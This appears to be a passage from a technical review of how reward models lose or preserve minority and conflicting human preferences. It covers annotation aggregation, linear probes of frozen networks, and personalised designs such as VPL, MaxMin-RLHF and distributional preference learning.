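A reward model that reflected disagreement would give two responses similar scores when annotators disagreed about which was better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models they trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. One model, trained on aggregated labels, predicted ratings on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 where annotators agreed and 0.86 where most of them called the responses equal. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties.

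Training on every annotation instead of an aggregate made the models less confident on all kinds of comparison, even those where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the response it ranked higher fell from 79% to 67% where annotators agreed and from 66% to 58% where they saw a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that such models still scored contested comparisons much like agreed ones, probably because a model has to judge from the text alone whether people will disagree about a new pair. Annotators often disagree about length and format, but a model that has learned to reward detail will give the longer response a high score whether or not people agree about it.

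How developers combine annotations also affects what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained language models on the results without a separate reward model.

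| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous cases only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives the model more data, but that can't be the main reason it did better, since the rounded average did almost as well with one label per response. A single dissenter can change an average but not a majority vote. The unanimous cases did worst partly because there were few of them, as raters disagreed on 85% of responses. The experiment shows that majority voting discards useful information. It doesn't show that keeping every rating serves dissenters better, because the language model GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs by a single standard of toxicity.

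### Preferences that oppose the general pattern

Some preferences contradict a rule that holds for most of the data, such as "the longer answer is better". Verhoeven and colleagues found that their models applied such rules too widely to new comparisons and had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the comparisons that the models predicted well only when trained on them were typically ones where the user had chosen a very brief response. Comparisons where the user preferred a refusal to an answer were also hard to predict. These models would serve people who like short or cautious answers badly, even if such people made up a fair share of users.

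By contrast, the models did only moderately well on comparisons about politically charged topics, even after training on them. One would expect this when a single score has to represent users with opposite views.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, measured opposition to a general model more directly. They began with an existing reward model trained on broad preference data, which they call the global model, and tested it on PRISM participants from seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It was right 59% of the time on average. They then trained a version for each country in several ways. One method keeps only the training comparisons that the global model gets wrong. Another keeps everything but gives each comparison the weight

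weight = min(1, e^(m/β))

where m is the global model's margin in favour of the response the person chose, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a comparison that the global model gets wrong by 0.5 has a weight of 0.61, and one that it gets wrong by 3 has a weight of 0.05.

The table splits the test comparisons by whether the global model was right. The middle two columns show how often each new model was right in each case. The first of these columns is calculated from the published figures, averaged over the seven countries.

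| Training on a country's comparisons | Global model was right | Global model was wrong | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 87% | 27% | 62.1% |
| All, weighted | 92% | 18% | 61.1% |
| Only those the global model gets wrong | 36% | 63% | 46.9% |
| Only those it gets wrong, weighted | 78% | 41% | 62.7% |

Ordinary training on a country's own data corrected only about a quarter of the global model's errors. Training on the errors alone corrected 63% of them, but it also overturned 64% of the rankings that had been right. Because every training example contradicted the global model, the resulting models had apparently learned to contradict it whether or not it was right, rather than learning what people in each country wanted.

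Adding the weights reversed most of the loss. In a further test that used weights throughout, a looser filter that also kept some narrow agreements reached 63.7% overall, compared with 60.3% for the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. The disagreements therefore contain useful information about a country's preferences.

However, the weights are designed to reduce the influence of the strongest disagreements. Oh and colleagues argue that a choice that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be an error, and they treat a very high score on the global model's errors as a possible sign of bias. That may be reasonable for noisy data, but the method can't distinguish errors from sincere preferences that directly oppose the consensus, so those preferences would be lost first.

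Common preferences can also be lost this way. Dong and colleagues, whose PersonalLLM simulation included a user at odds with the majority, also studied P-SOUPS, a dataset of simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. On 98% of its comparisons, at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. Each user agreed with the majority 51% to 59% of the time, so none was a minority user, which the researchers define as someone who agrees less than 50% of the time. Yet a model that followed the majority perfectly would do little better than guessing for any user. More training data did not improve the P-SOUPS results of two methods that received information about the user, GPO and a model with the user's identity added to the prompt.

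### Preferences that depend on context

A single score can satisfy people with different needs if the prompt states those needs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether existing reward models use this information. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each made one of the responses the best choice. In a task about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

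A model that ignored the stated need and always ranked the four responses in the same order would be right on exactly half of the pairs and pick the best response 25% of the time. The highest scores among 24 reward models were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% for picking the best response. The 49.3% score is only about a third of the way from the fixed ranking's 25% to a perfect score.

Missing information cannot explain these failures, and model size does not seem to be the main cause either. The 49.3% came from a general-purpose language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked the responses in words, while a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.2%. The larger model was also much less stable when Zhou and Li rephrased a prompt twice without changing its meaning. It gave the same ranking all three times in 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the smaller model. They conclude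 that lack of capacity is not the only problem and that the scoring methods are brittle.

The benchmark measures sensitivity to context, not disagreement between people. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and decided which response suited which prompt, and there is no figure for how often people would agree. Still, a reward model that misses a need stated in the prompt will probably also miss one it has to infer from a user's past choices.

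### Small groups and demographic audits

The evidence that rarity alone is harmful is weaker. *P-GenRM* (2026) introduces a personalised reward model of the same name and clusters PRISM users into groups of very unequal size. The model's accuracy was 65.3% over all comparisons and 65.2% when every group counted equally, so it was about as accurate for the small groups as for the large ones. However, the model receives information about the user, and a small group may agree with the larger ones on most questions. The result is compatible with the losses in PAFO's simulations, where rare preferences contradicted common ones.

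Audits of demographic groups usually measure whose opinions a reward model's scores resemble, rather than which preferences are lost first. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models with the survey answers of many demographic groups in OpinionQA, a dataset of public-opinion questions. How closely a model matched people's opinions depended most on the model. But different models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between the models' rankings of groups. Choosing another reward model may therefore improve the match for everyone without changing which groups are matched worst.

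Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared average scores instead. They gave eight reward models 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics, and treated the fields as occupational groups. In every model, the average scores of the two fields differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs. They call this unfair because they assume that expert abstracts are equally good in every field.

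These averages are weak evidence of lost preferences. Bradley-Terry training compares responses to the same prompt, so a model can give all responses about economics lower scores without ranking any of them wrongly. The study's measure of unfairness also depends on an arbitrary zero point, because it divides the largest difference between two fields by the average score. Average scores of 1 and 3 differ by 100% on this measure, but adding 10 to every score reduces the difference to 17% without changing any ranking. The study's finding that the best reward models are also the fairest is based on the reported values of this measure, which range from about 10% to 263%.

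Even a well-designed audit has to group people somehow, and people in the same group often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' survey, men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But there was also disagreement within each group. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups, so a model could match women's average rating and still be wrong for many women.

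### Lost preferences or noisy labels?

A reward model may score lower on a group because that group's answers are less consistent, so low accuracy does not prove that the model has lost the group's preferences. If one group reports its preferences correctly 90% of the time and another 70%, a model that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would still score 20 points lower on the second.

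Accuracy on PRISM is low for everyone. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled reward model with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted 64.0% of comparisons from new users, about three points more than a model with half a billion. It is unclear how much of the remaining 36% any model could predict.

Annotators' choices may not be firm enough to predict. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed the swap in only 9% of these cases, and many gave reasons for the choice they had not made. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 56% of the time. Some of the weak preferences that reward models seem to lose may hardly exist except when someone has to choose.

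Having each person judge many contested comparisons more than once would help settle this, but available datasets contain too few judgements per person or no repeats. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study rated five responses each. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators. Some annotators of the Reddit summaries judged thousands of pairs, but Dong and colleagues could not determine how consistent each person was.

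### Who is worst served?

Studies of real people give different answers. Among the seven countries that Oh and colleagues tested, Mexico came last with both of their global models, at 52%. The order of the others depended on the model. South Africa came first with one and fourth with the other, and Chile moved from sixth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only 0.36, compared with 0.67 across demographic groups in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Mexico's result also rests on few people, since the test sets contained about 15% of each country's participants. Oh and colleagues left out the United States and Britain, whose views they treat as the majority's, so their results don't show how much worse the other countries fared than those two.

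Verhoeven and colleagues found that user information explained little of their models' performance on PRISM. On Community, the models were much worse at predicting the preferences of new users with at most a secondary school education. These users did not differ from the others in their command of English or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at people with less education, so the gap may be due to something about that round rather than education itself.

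## Can the lost preferences still be read inside the network?

A pooled reward model that ranks a minority's favourite responses last may still contain the information needed to rank them first. The model computes the score only in its last step, when a linear output layer takes a weighted sum of the several thousand numbers in the network's internal representation, or hidden state.

Suppose one of these numbers measures how detailed a response is and another how warm it is, and pooled training has given them weights of 1 and 0.1. Response A is more detailed by 1 unit, and B is warmer by 2. A's margin is 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.1 = +0.8, so the model ranks A first. For people who care mostly about warmth, with weights of 0.2 and 1, the margin should be 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 1 = −1.8, which puts B first. New weights would rank the responses correctly for them, but only because the hidden state still contains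 a measure of warmth.

Without user information, the hidden state cannot reveal which annotator made a choice, but it may still register the qualities on which annotators disagree.

### The frozen-network test

To find out where a preference was lost, a developer can freeze the trained network and fit only a new output layer, called a linear probe, to the minority's comparisons. For each comparison, the developer runs both responses through the network and subtracts one response's hidden state from the other's. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the minority's choices from these differences.

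The developer compares the new output with the old one and with a full minority specialist, using comparisons held back from training. By analogy with the recovered share,

readable share = (new output's accuracy − old output's accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy − old output's accuracy)

If the old output is right 40% of the time for the minority, the specialist 80% and the new output 75%, the new output closes 35 points of the 40-point gap. The readable share is then 88%, and most of the loss happened at the output. If the new output reaches only 45%, the share is 13%, and the features are either missing or in a form that a linear layer cannot read. Training a small nonlinear network on the same hidden states can help distinguish these cases.

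The test is uninformative when the minority wants the exact opposite of the majority. If the old output matches the majority's choices 79% of the time, it matches the minority's 21% of the time, and flipping its sign raises that to 79% without any training. Preferences about qualities that the pooled score mostly ignores, like warmth in the example, make a better test.

A high readable share also doesn't mean that one score can serve everyone, since the new output is for the minority alone.

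### Last-layer retraining

The test has a precedent in image classification. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies classifiers that rely on misleading patterns in their training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but in 95% of the training images the background (water or land) matches the type of bird. A network trained in the ordinary way does badly on images where the two don't match.

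They kept the trained network, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one to a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any group in each of four datasets, including Waterbirds. The last column is for Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels and puts more weight on whichever group has the highest loss.

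| Task | Old last layer | New last layer | Whole network, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Contradiction between sentences (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On three of the four tasks, training a new last layer did about as well as retraining the whole network, so the original network already had the features. Average accuracy fell slightly, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

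Pretraining may explain part of this, because the Waterbirds network had already learned from many photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pairs of images, one easy to classify and one harder, where only the harder image determined the right answer. When the easy image always matched the answer in training, the networks scored 0% on test pairs where the two images disagreed. A new last layer could still classify the harder image if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. By analogy, a reward model is most likely to lack the features for a preference if they are hard to recognise and an easier cue always accompanies them in training.

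Later work qualified these results. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that on medical data the method can help the worst-served group but still leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading patterns. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's success mainly to a better balance of groups in the data used for the new layer. Unlike conflicting preferences, the waterbird task has one correct label for each image regardless of the background, so one new layer can be right for every group.

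### Controls

A probe can seem to find a preference that isn't there, because with 4,096 features it can fit any labels on 300 comparisons. One control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of layer. Accuracy on held-out comparisons should then fall to about 50%.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used this control on language models rather than reward models in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They asked three models to write statements as each of 552 US politicians and trained probes to predict the politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale. In Llama-2-7b-chat, they fitted a separate linear probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true positions. With shuffled positions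 the correlation was about 0.15, presumably above zero because the best of so many probes will do somewhat well by chance. Small nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones on this model.

Another control is to fit the same probe to the base network, before any preference training. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear output on frozen features from models of images and text is enough for strong reward modelling. If a minority's preferences are as readable in the base network as in the reward model, preference training preserved them but did not introduce them.

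The gap in probe accuracy between a base model and a further-trained version can be small. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes probes that predict the preferred reply in HH-RLHF from language models' hidden states. Under one procedure, the probe was right 55.5% of the time on the base model, and 56.5% and 57.0% of the time on two versions with further training. Only the gain to 57.0% was statistically distinguishable from zero.

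The test comparisons should also use prompts that the probe has not seen. If several people judge the same responses and the developer splits the data by comparison, the probe can memorise which responses tend to win. Even new prompts don't protect against a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found one in the published code for LoRe, which fits user weights on fixed features. The code stored each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text contained brackets and quotation marks that the chosen text lacked. Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this flaw and 59% without it. Bose and colleagues told Eldagla, Rane and colleagues that the flaw had affected LoRe's published accuracies, which may explain why Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its ten-point gain on PRISM.

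### Probes of reward models

Eldagla and colleagues came closest to running the frozen-network test on a reward model. They froze Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model, and fitted new outputs to the choices of users in PRISM and Community Alignment (called Community above). Each user's output was the sum of a shared part and a personal part.

On a single split of the data, using the shared part alone instead of the original output raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3% on PRISM and from 63.6% to 70.5% on Community Alignment. The hidden states therefore contained information about these people's preferences that the original output did not use. This suggests fitting a new output to everybody's comparisons as another control for a minority probe. Otherwise, a gain from adapting to the dataset could be mistaken for a recovered minority preference.

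Including the personal parts did not improve accuracy on Community Alignment. Across all settings, it changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The personal parts did not help the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons either. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a personal part for each new user from five comparisons, accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

To check that the method could detect conflict, the researchers simulated 60 users who often wanted opposite things. A single output shared by all users was right 52% of the time, while a separate output for each user was right 91% of the time. They also planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's hidden states, where separate outputs reached 88% and a shared one 57%. If PRISM's real users had been as sharply divided along a direction that a linear output can read, the experiment would probably have shown it. Their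 disagreements may be weaker, encoded nonlinearly in this network, absent from it, or partly noise. The experiment did not pool the comparisons of people who share a rare preference, and it did not test a minority specialist.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same Community Alignment data, did find a small benefit from personalisation. The study applied a sparse autoencoder to the difference between the text embeddings of two responses, so its results describe the data and not a reward model's layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes a list of numbers as a few active features, each ideally with a simple meaning. With about four active features per comparison, simple predictors achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance.

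The feature on which annotators differed most was a preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting only this feature for each annotator raised AUC, a measure of how well a model separates chosen from rejected responses, by up to 1.1%. Estimating one number per person takes far less data than estimating a whole set of weights, which may be why Movva and colleagues found a benefit where Eldagla and colleagues did not.

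The method also shows when a dataset cannot be used to measure a preference. If both responses in every pair are bulleted lists, a probe cannot learn who prefers paragraphs, even if the network represents the difference perfectly.

Other probes suggest that preference training can make some features harder to read. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen reward models to judge six qualities of a response. On harmlessness, the classifier was right 54.5% of the time for UltraRM-13B, compared with 78.1% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, a baseline model of the same size. On helpfulness, it was right 74.5% of the time for UltraRM-13B and 61.3% for Llama-2-13B-Chat.

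The harmlessness result may be a failure of the probe. A much smaller reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 54.5%, which would happen if both classifiers gave every response the more common label. A third model scored 67.3% when the classifier chose between two levels of harm but 79.3% when it chose among three, which should be harder. Huo and colleagues trained each classifier on the data only once. They also say their baselines were trained as reward models, so it is unclear how much preference training the Llama model had received.

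*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by applying the same probe to Llama reward models that learned from a weaker model's labels in different ways. A method called ANCHOR left preferences more readable than plain training did, by 4.1 points on the original dataset and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on two others. The probe predicted overall preference, so the result does not show which qualities became easier to read.

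Scores alone cannot show where a preference was lost. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' scores differed widely, and in further tests the models systematically gave low scores to references to groups such as Black people and Jews. One model gave "blacks" and "pathologist" the same score, −9.25, close to the −9.31 it gave "killers". Its hidden states very probably distinguish these words, but confirming that would require a probe.

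### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the information affects the score. In the example, the hidden state encodes warmth, but the old output gives it a weight of only 0.1. To test whether the network uses a feature, a researcher can change the feature and see whether the score changes.

If w is the old output's weight vector and v is the direction found by the probe, moving the last hidden state by α along v changes the score by α(w·v). When w and v are perpendicular, the move doesn't change the score, however accurate the probe is. To see the effect of a change in an earlier layer, the researcher has to run the rest of the network, and should compare that effect with the effect of equally large changes in random directions.

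However, the angle between two outputs is a poor guide to how similarly they rank responses. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiment on PRISM, the new shared output was almost perpendicular to the old one (cosine 0.01), yet their scores correlated at 0.63. This can happen when qualities tend to occur together, because two outputs that use different features can then give high scores to many of the same responses.

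Kim, Evans and Schein tested whether language models use the political directions their probes had found. While the models wrote about nine policy issues, the researchers pushed the activations of the most predictive attention heads towards the liberal or the conservative end. The slant of the text moved in the intended direction on all nine issues, though more reliably on some than others. Very large pushes made the text incoherent. The models therefore have a political direction that can influence what they write, but the experiment does not show that a reward model's score depends on such a direction.

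Sparse autoencoders can make explicit how features inside a reward model affect its score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model that keeps the first half of a language model's layers and converts their final hidden state into sparse features. The score is a weighted sum of these features, so a feature contributes only if it is active and has a nonzero weight. When the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers to safety prompts rose and the other scores hardly changed.

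This transparency did not reduce the model's accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model and 68.4 for a version of SARM that started with random features. The features' meanings are less certain, because a language model names them from examples. One feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" also responded to a mild joke about a bar and to advice on keeping a low profile. SARM's evaluation did not compare groups of people, so it is unknown whether its features cover rare preferences.

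### Testing a merged model

None of these studies ran the frozen-network test on a merged or distilled reward model. The base-network control would be especially important in that test, because a merged model may keep what the base model could already recognise but lose what the minority specialist learned.

Suppose a merged model's old output is right for the minority 40% of the time, a new output on the base network 62%, and the full specialist 80%. The result for a new output on the merged network would then have one of these meanings:

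| New output on the merged network | Meaning |
|---|---|
| About 78% | Merging kept the useful features, and the loss happened at the output |
| About 62% | The minority's preferences are no more readable than before preference training |
| About 50% | Merging made features that the base network already had harder to read |

Even the 78% result would not prove that the features came from the minority specialist, since the other specialists might have learned them too. A merge that leaves out the minority specialist would show whether they had. The middle result alone would not show that the minority specialist's features are gone, because a nonlinear probe might still find them.

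Ramé and colleagues' two-layer network gives some reason to expect that a large share of the lost preferences can still be read. If only one specialist in five can detect a feature, averaging the specialists' weights cuts the feature's effect to 1/25, because the detector and its output weight each shrink to a fifth. A new output can restore the full effect by giving the weakened detector five times the specialist's original output weight. This will fail if the other specialists' features drown out the weak signal, or if regularisation keeps the new weight from growing large enough.

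The Community Alignment annotators who prefer paragraphs would be a good group for a first test, because their preference is real, uncommon and easy to describe. The test would need a fairly large sample. With 300 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about five points, which is small enough to distinguish 78% from 62% but not from 80%. Format is easy for a network to recognise, so success with this group would be only weak evidence that preferences about a response's meaning can be read too.

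## Which designs let one model keep several preferences apart?

Designs that keep preferences apart either give the reward model information about the user as input or have it output more than one score for each response. They differ in what the developer must record about annotators and what information the finished model needs about the user.

| Addition to the single score | What training requires | What the finished model requires |
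|---|---|---|
| An embedding for each user | Who made each choice | The user's identity |
| A code worked out from past choices | Who made each choice | Some of the user's choices |
| Examples of a group's preferences | Which group made each choice | Some of the group's choices |
| A separate output or model for each group | Who made each choice, or their group | The user's group, or a rule for combining groups |
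| A distribution of scores for each response | Nothing about the annotators | Nothing about the user |
| A set of complete reward functions | Anonymous choices or vote shares | A way to pick or combine functions |

### Telling the model who is asking

P-RLHF, the base model in the PAFO experiment, gives each known user an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model reads along with the text. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, one version of the embedding for user i is

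eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

where e₀ is the same for everybody and oᵢ is the user's own offset. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together. Only user i's comparisons adjust oᵢ directly, so if offsets start near zero, someone who has judged very little keeps an embedding close to e₀. A new user has no offset and gets e₀ itself, which represents what users have in common. Newcomers can still describe their tastes in words, which the model reads as ordinary text.

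VPL replaces the stored embedding with a code that an encoder network works out from the user's past choices, so it can also serve people who supplied no training data. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) tests the method in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks with conflicting preferences. The encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, and a second network, the decoder, scores responses using a code drawn from it. As Kim and Kim write the objective, training maximises

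average log-probability of a user's choices − β × KL(the user's code distribution ‖ a standard normal distribution)

If a user's choices reveal little about their preferences, the encoder avoids the penalty by returning the standard normal distribution, which is the same for every user. The scores then no longer depend on the user.

The penalty can also outweigh the benefit of using the code, even when the evidence is good. In the example of the hundred people, a code that reveals whether someone belongs to the 80% or the 20% lowers the average loss by up to 0.50, but it adds an average penalty of at least 0.50β, because 0.50 is the amount of information in an 80/20 label. If the groups disagree on only one comparison in ten, the code lowers the average loss by at most 0.05, so the model does better on the objective by ignoring the code unless β is below 0.1.

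Kim and Kim suggest that VPL's codes become uninformative because noisy choices and varied texts make the encoder hard to train, and because a strong decoder can predict most choices from the prompt and response alone. On a simple dataset about pets, the code kept working with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but stopped responding to users' choices with an 8-billion-parameter one, so a larger model can make this failure worse.

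Their remedy turns the reversal test described earlier into a training goal. An extra loss trains the encoder so that reversing all of a user's choices flips the sign of the average code but leaves its spread unchanged. The decoder also learns to rely more on the code when its signal is strong and less when it is uncertain. The remedy reduced the failure and improved predictions, but by design it still falls back on common preferences for users the model has little information about.

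*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces GPO, which learns to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. Each training step picks a group at random and splits its data into context points, which the model sees, and target points, which it must predict. The number of context points varies so the model learns to handle different amounts of evidence. At test time, the model adapts to a new group from a few examples, without further training. With no informative examples, the best prediction is the average over the training groups. Each group counts equally in that average, whatever its size, but if every user is a separate group, common preferences again dominate the average.

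Part of this fallback is unavoidable. Suppose that 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority pick A on each question, and that the minority makes up 20% of users. Each B answer multiplies the odds that a user belongs to the minority by 1.5, and each A answer divides them by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 4, so even a perfect predictor assigns the user to the majority until they have given four more B answers than A answers. A member of the minority takes 20 questions on average to reach that lead. If the minority makes up only 5% of users, the average is 40 questions.

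Questions that divide the groups more sharply require far fewer answers. If the groups split 90/10 and 10/90, one more B answer than A answers is enough for the 20% minority, and two more are enough for the 5% minority. The same reasoning applies to models that estimate each user's weights on a few basis rewards, such as the one by Shenfeld and colleagues.

### A reward model for each group

A developer who knows who made each choice, but not which group each person belongs to, can learn the groups and their reward models together. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with a version of expectation-maximisation. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all their choices taken together, then retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

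One test of the algorithm used 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups with different tastes. On each of three datasets, the algorithm assigned every user to the correct group within four rounds. However, the developer has to set the number of groups in advance, and the groups in this test were equal in size and clearly different. A small group may be harder to find, because a reward model that starts out fitting the majority slightly better can end up with most of the users.

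The clusters keep the preferences apart, but Chakraborty and colleagues want a single language model that serves everyone. At each step of reinforcement learning, their method, MaxMin-RLHF, finds the group whose average score for the current language model is lowest and updates the model to raise that score. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the resulting answers to those of the original Tulu model. The first comparison model learned from a single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from each group, and the second from one trained on a 10:1 mix.

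| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The clustering experiment used groups of equal size, so the 1:1 model is a fairer comparison than the 10:1 model. MaxMin's lead over the 1:1 model is eight points for one group and at most three for the other five, and each test used only 50 prompts. Much of MaxMin's improvement over the 10:1 model could therefore have come from balancing the data.

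The rule also requires identifying the worst-off group, which Bradley-Terry scores alone can't do because they have no fixed zero point. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) acknowledges this problem and avoids it by assuming that every score is a weighted sum of fixed features, with no constant added. This fixes a zero point, but its position depends on the features rather than on how well the system serves anyone. Scale is also a problem, because the model learns larger margins for a group whose members agree with each other, and this alone can make that group look better off.

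### Sharing features between groups

Mukherjee and colleagues developed their method for cases where the worst-off group is also small. In those cases, MaxMin-RLHF is meant to help the group whose reward model was trained on the least data. When they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities, MaxMin-RLHF approached parity between the groups only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

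SharedRep-RLHF keeps a separate output for each group but makes the groups share most of what they learn. It attaches a shared linear layer to a frozen language model and gives each group its own output on top. In symbols, group u's parameters are

θ_u = B w_u

where everybody's comparisons train the matrix B and w_u holds the group's own weights. The weights cannot be negative and add up to one, as in LoRe. If both groups like concise answers, the majority's comparisons can teach the shared layer to recognise conciseness, and the minority's comparisons only have to show how much it matters to them.

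The theoretical argument compares two upper bounds on the error in a group's parameters. The bound for separate reward models shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, while the bound for SharedRep-RLHF shrinks with the square root of the number from all groups. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons came from the minority, the second bound would be about ten times smaller, ignoring differences in the constants and in how the two bounds measure error. But the second bound cannot hold for every group as stated, because only a group's own comparisons can determine its weights. The weights of a group with a single comparison would still be poorly estimated, however much data the other groups supplied.

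The experiments used two groups with partly overlapping tastes. For film reviews, the majority wanted conciseness, and the minority's standard was 30% conciseness and 70% positive sentiment. For school mathematics problems, correctness made up 20% of both standards. The majority otherwise wanted brevity, and the minority wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions. The table gives the average score of the language model's responses by the minority's standard. Training on the true standards instead of learned ones produced scores of 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

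| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Perhaps the minority then had enough comparisons of its own, and the shared layer only restricted what its model could learn. MaxMin's mathematics score was lower at 5% than at 1%. More data should not lower the score, so chance differences between training runs probably affect these results. The overlap between the groups' tastes also favours sharing. Groups with opposite tastes could still share the features that recognise a quality,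 but the experiments did not test this.

### A range of scores for each response

Annotator identities are often missing, and then none of these methods can work as described. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for this situation. For each response, the network returns a distribution of scores that is meant to cover the different people or standards behind the data. In the simplest version, it returns an average μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

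P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the model predicts that nearly everyone prefers A. If both are 1, it predicts 76%. A second version, called categorical, divides the range of scores into bins and returns a probability for each bin.

The spread gives a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset. It is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' averages:

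r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average variance within responses)

On the HH-RLHF data, r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness judgements, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order. A low value is hard to interpret by itself, since 0.53 came from mixed data in the first version and from harmlessness data alone in the categorical one. Annotators' random errors also widen the distributions, and Siththaranjan and colleagues count these errors as hidden context too.

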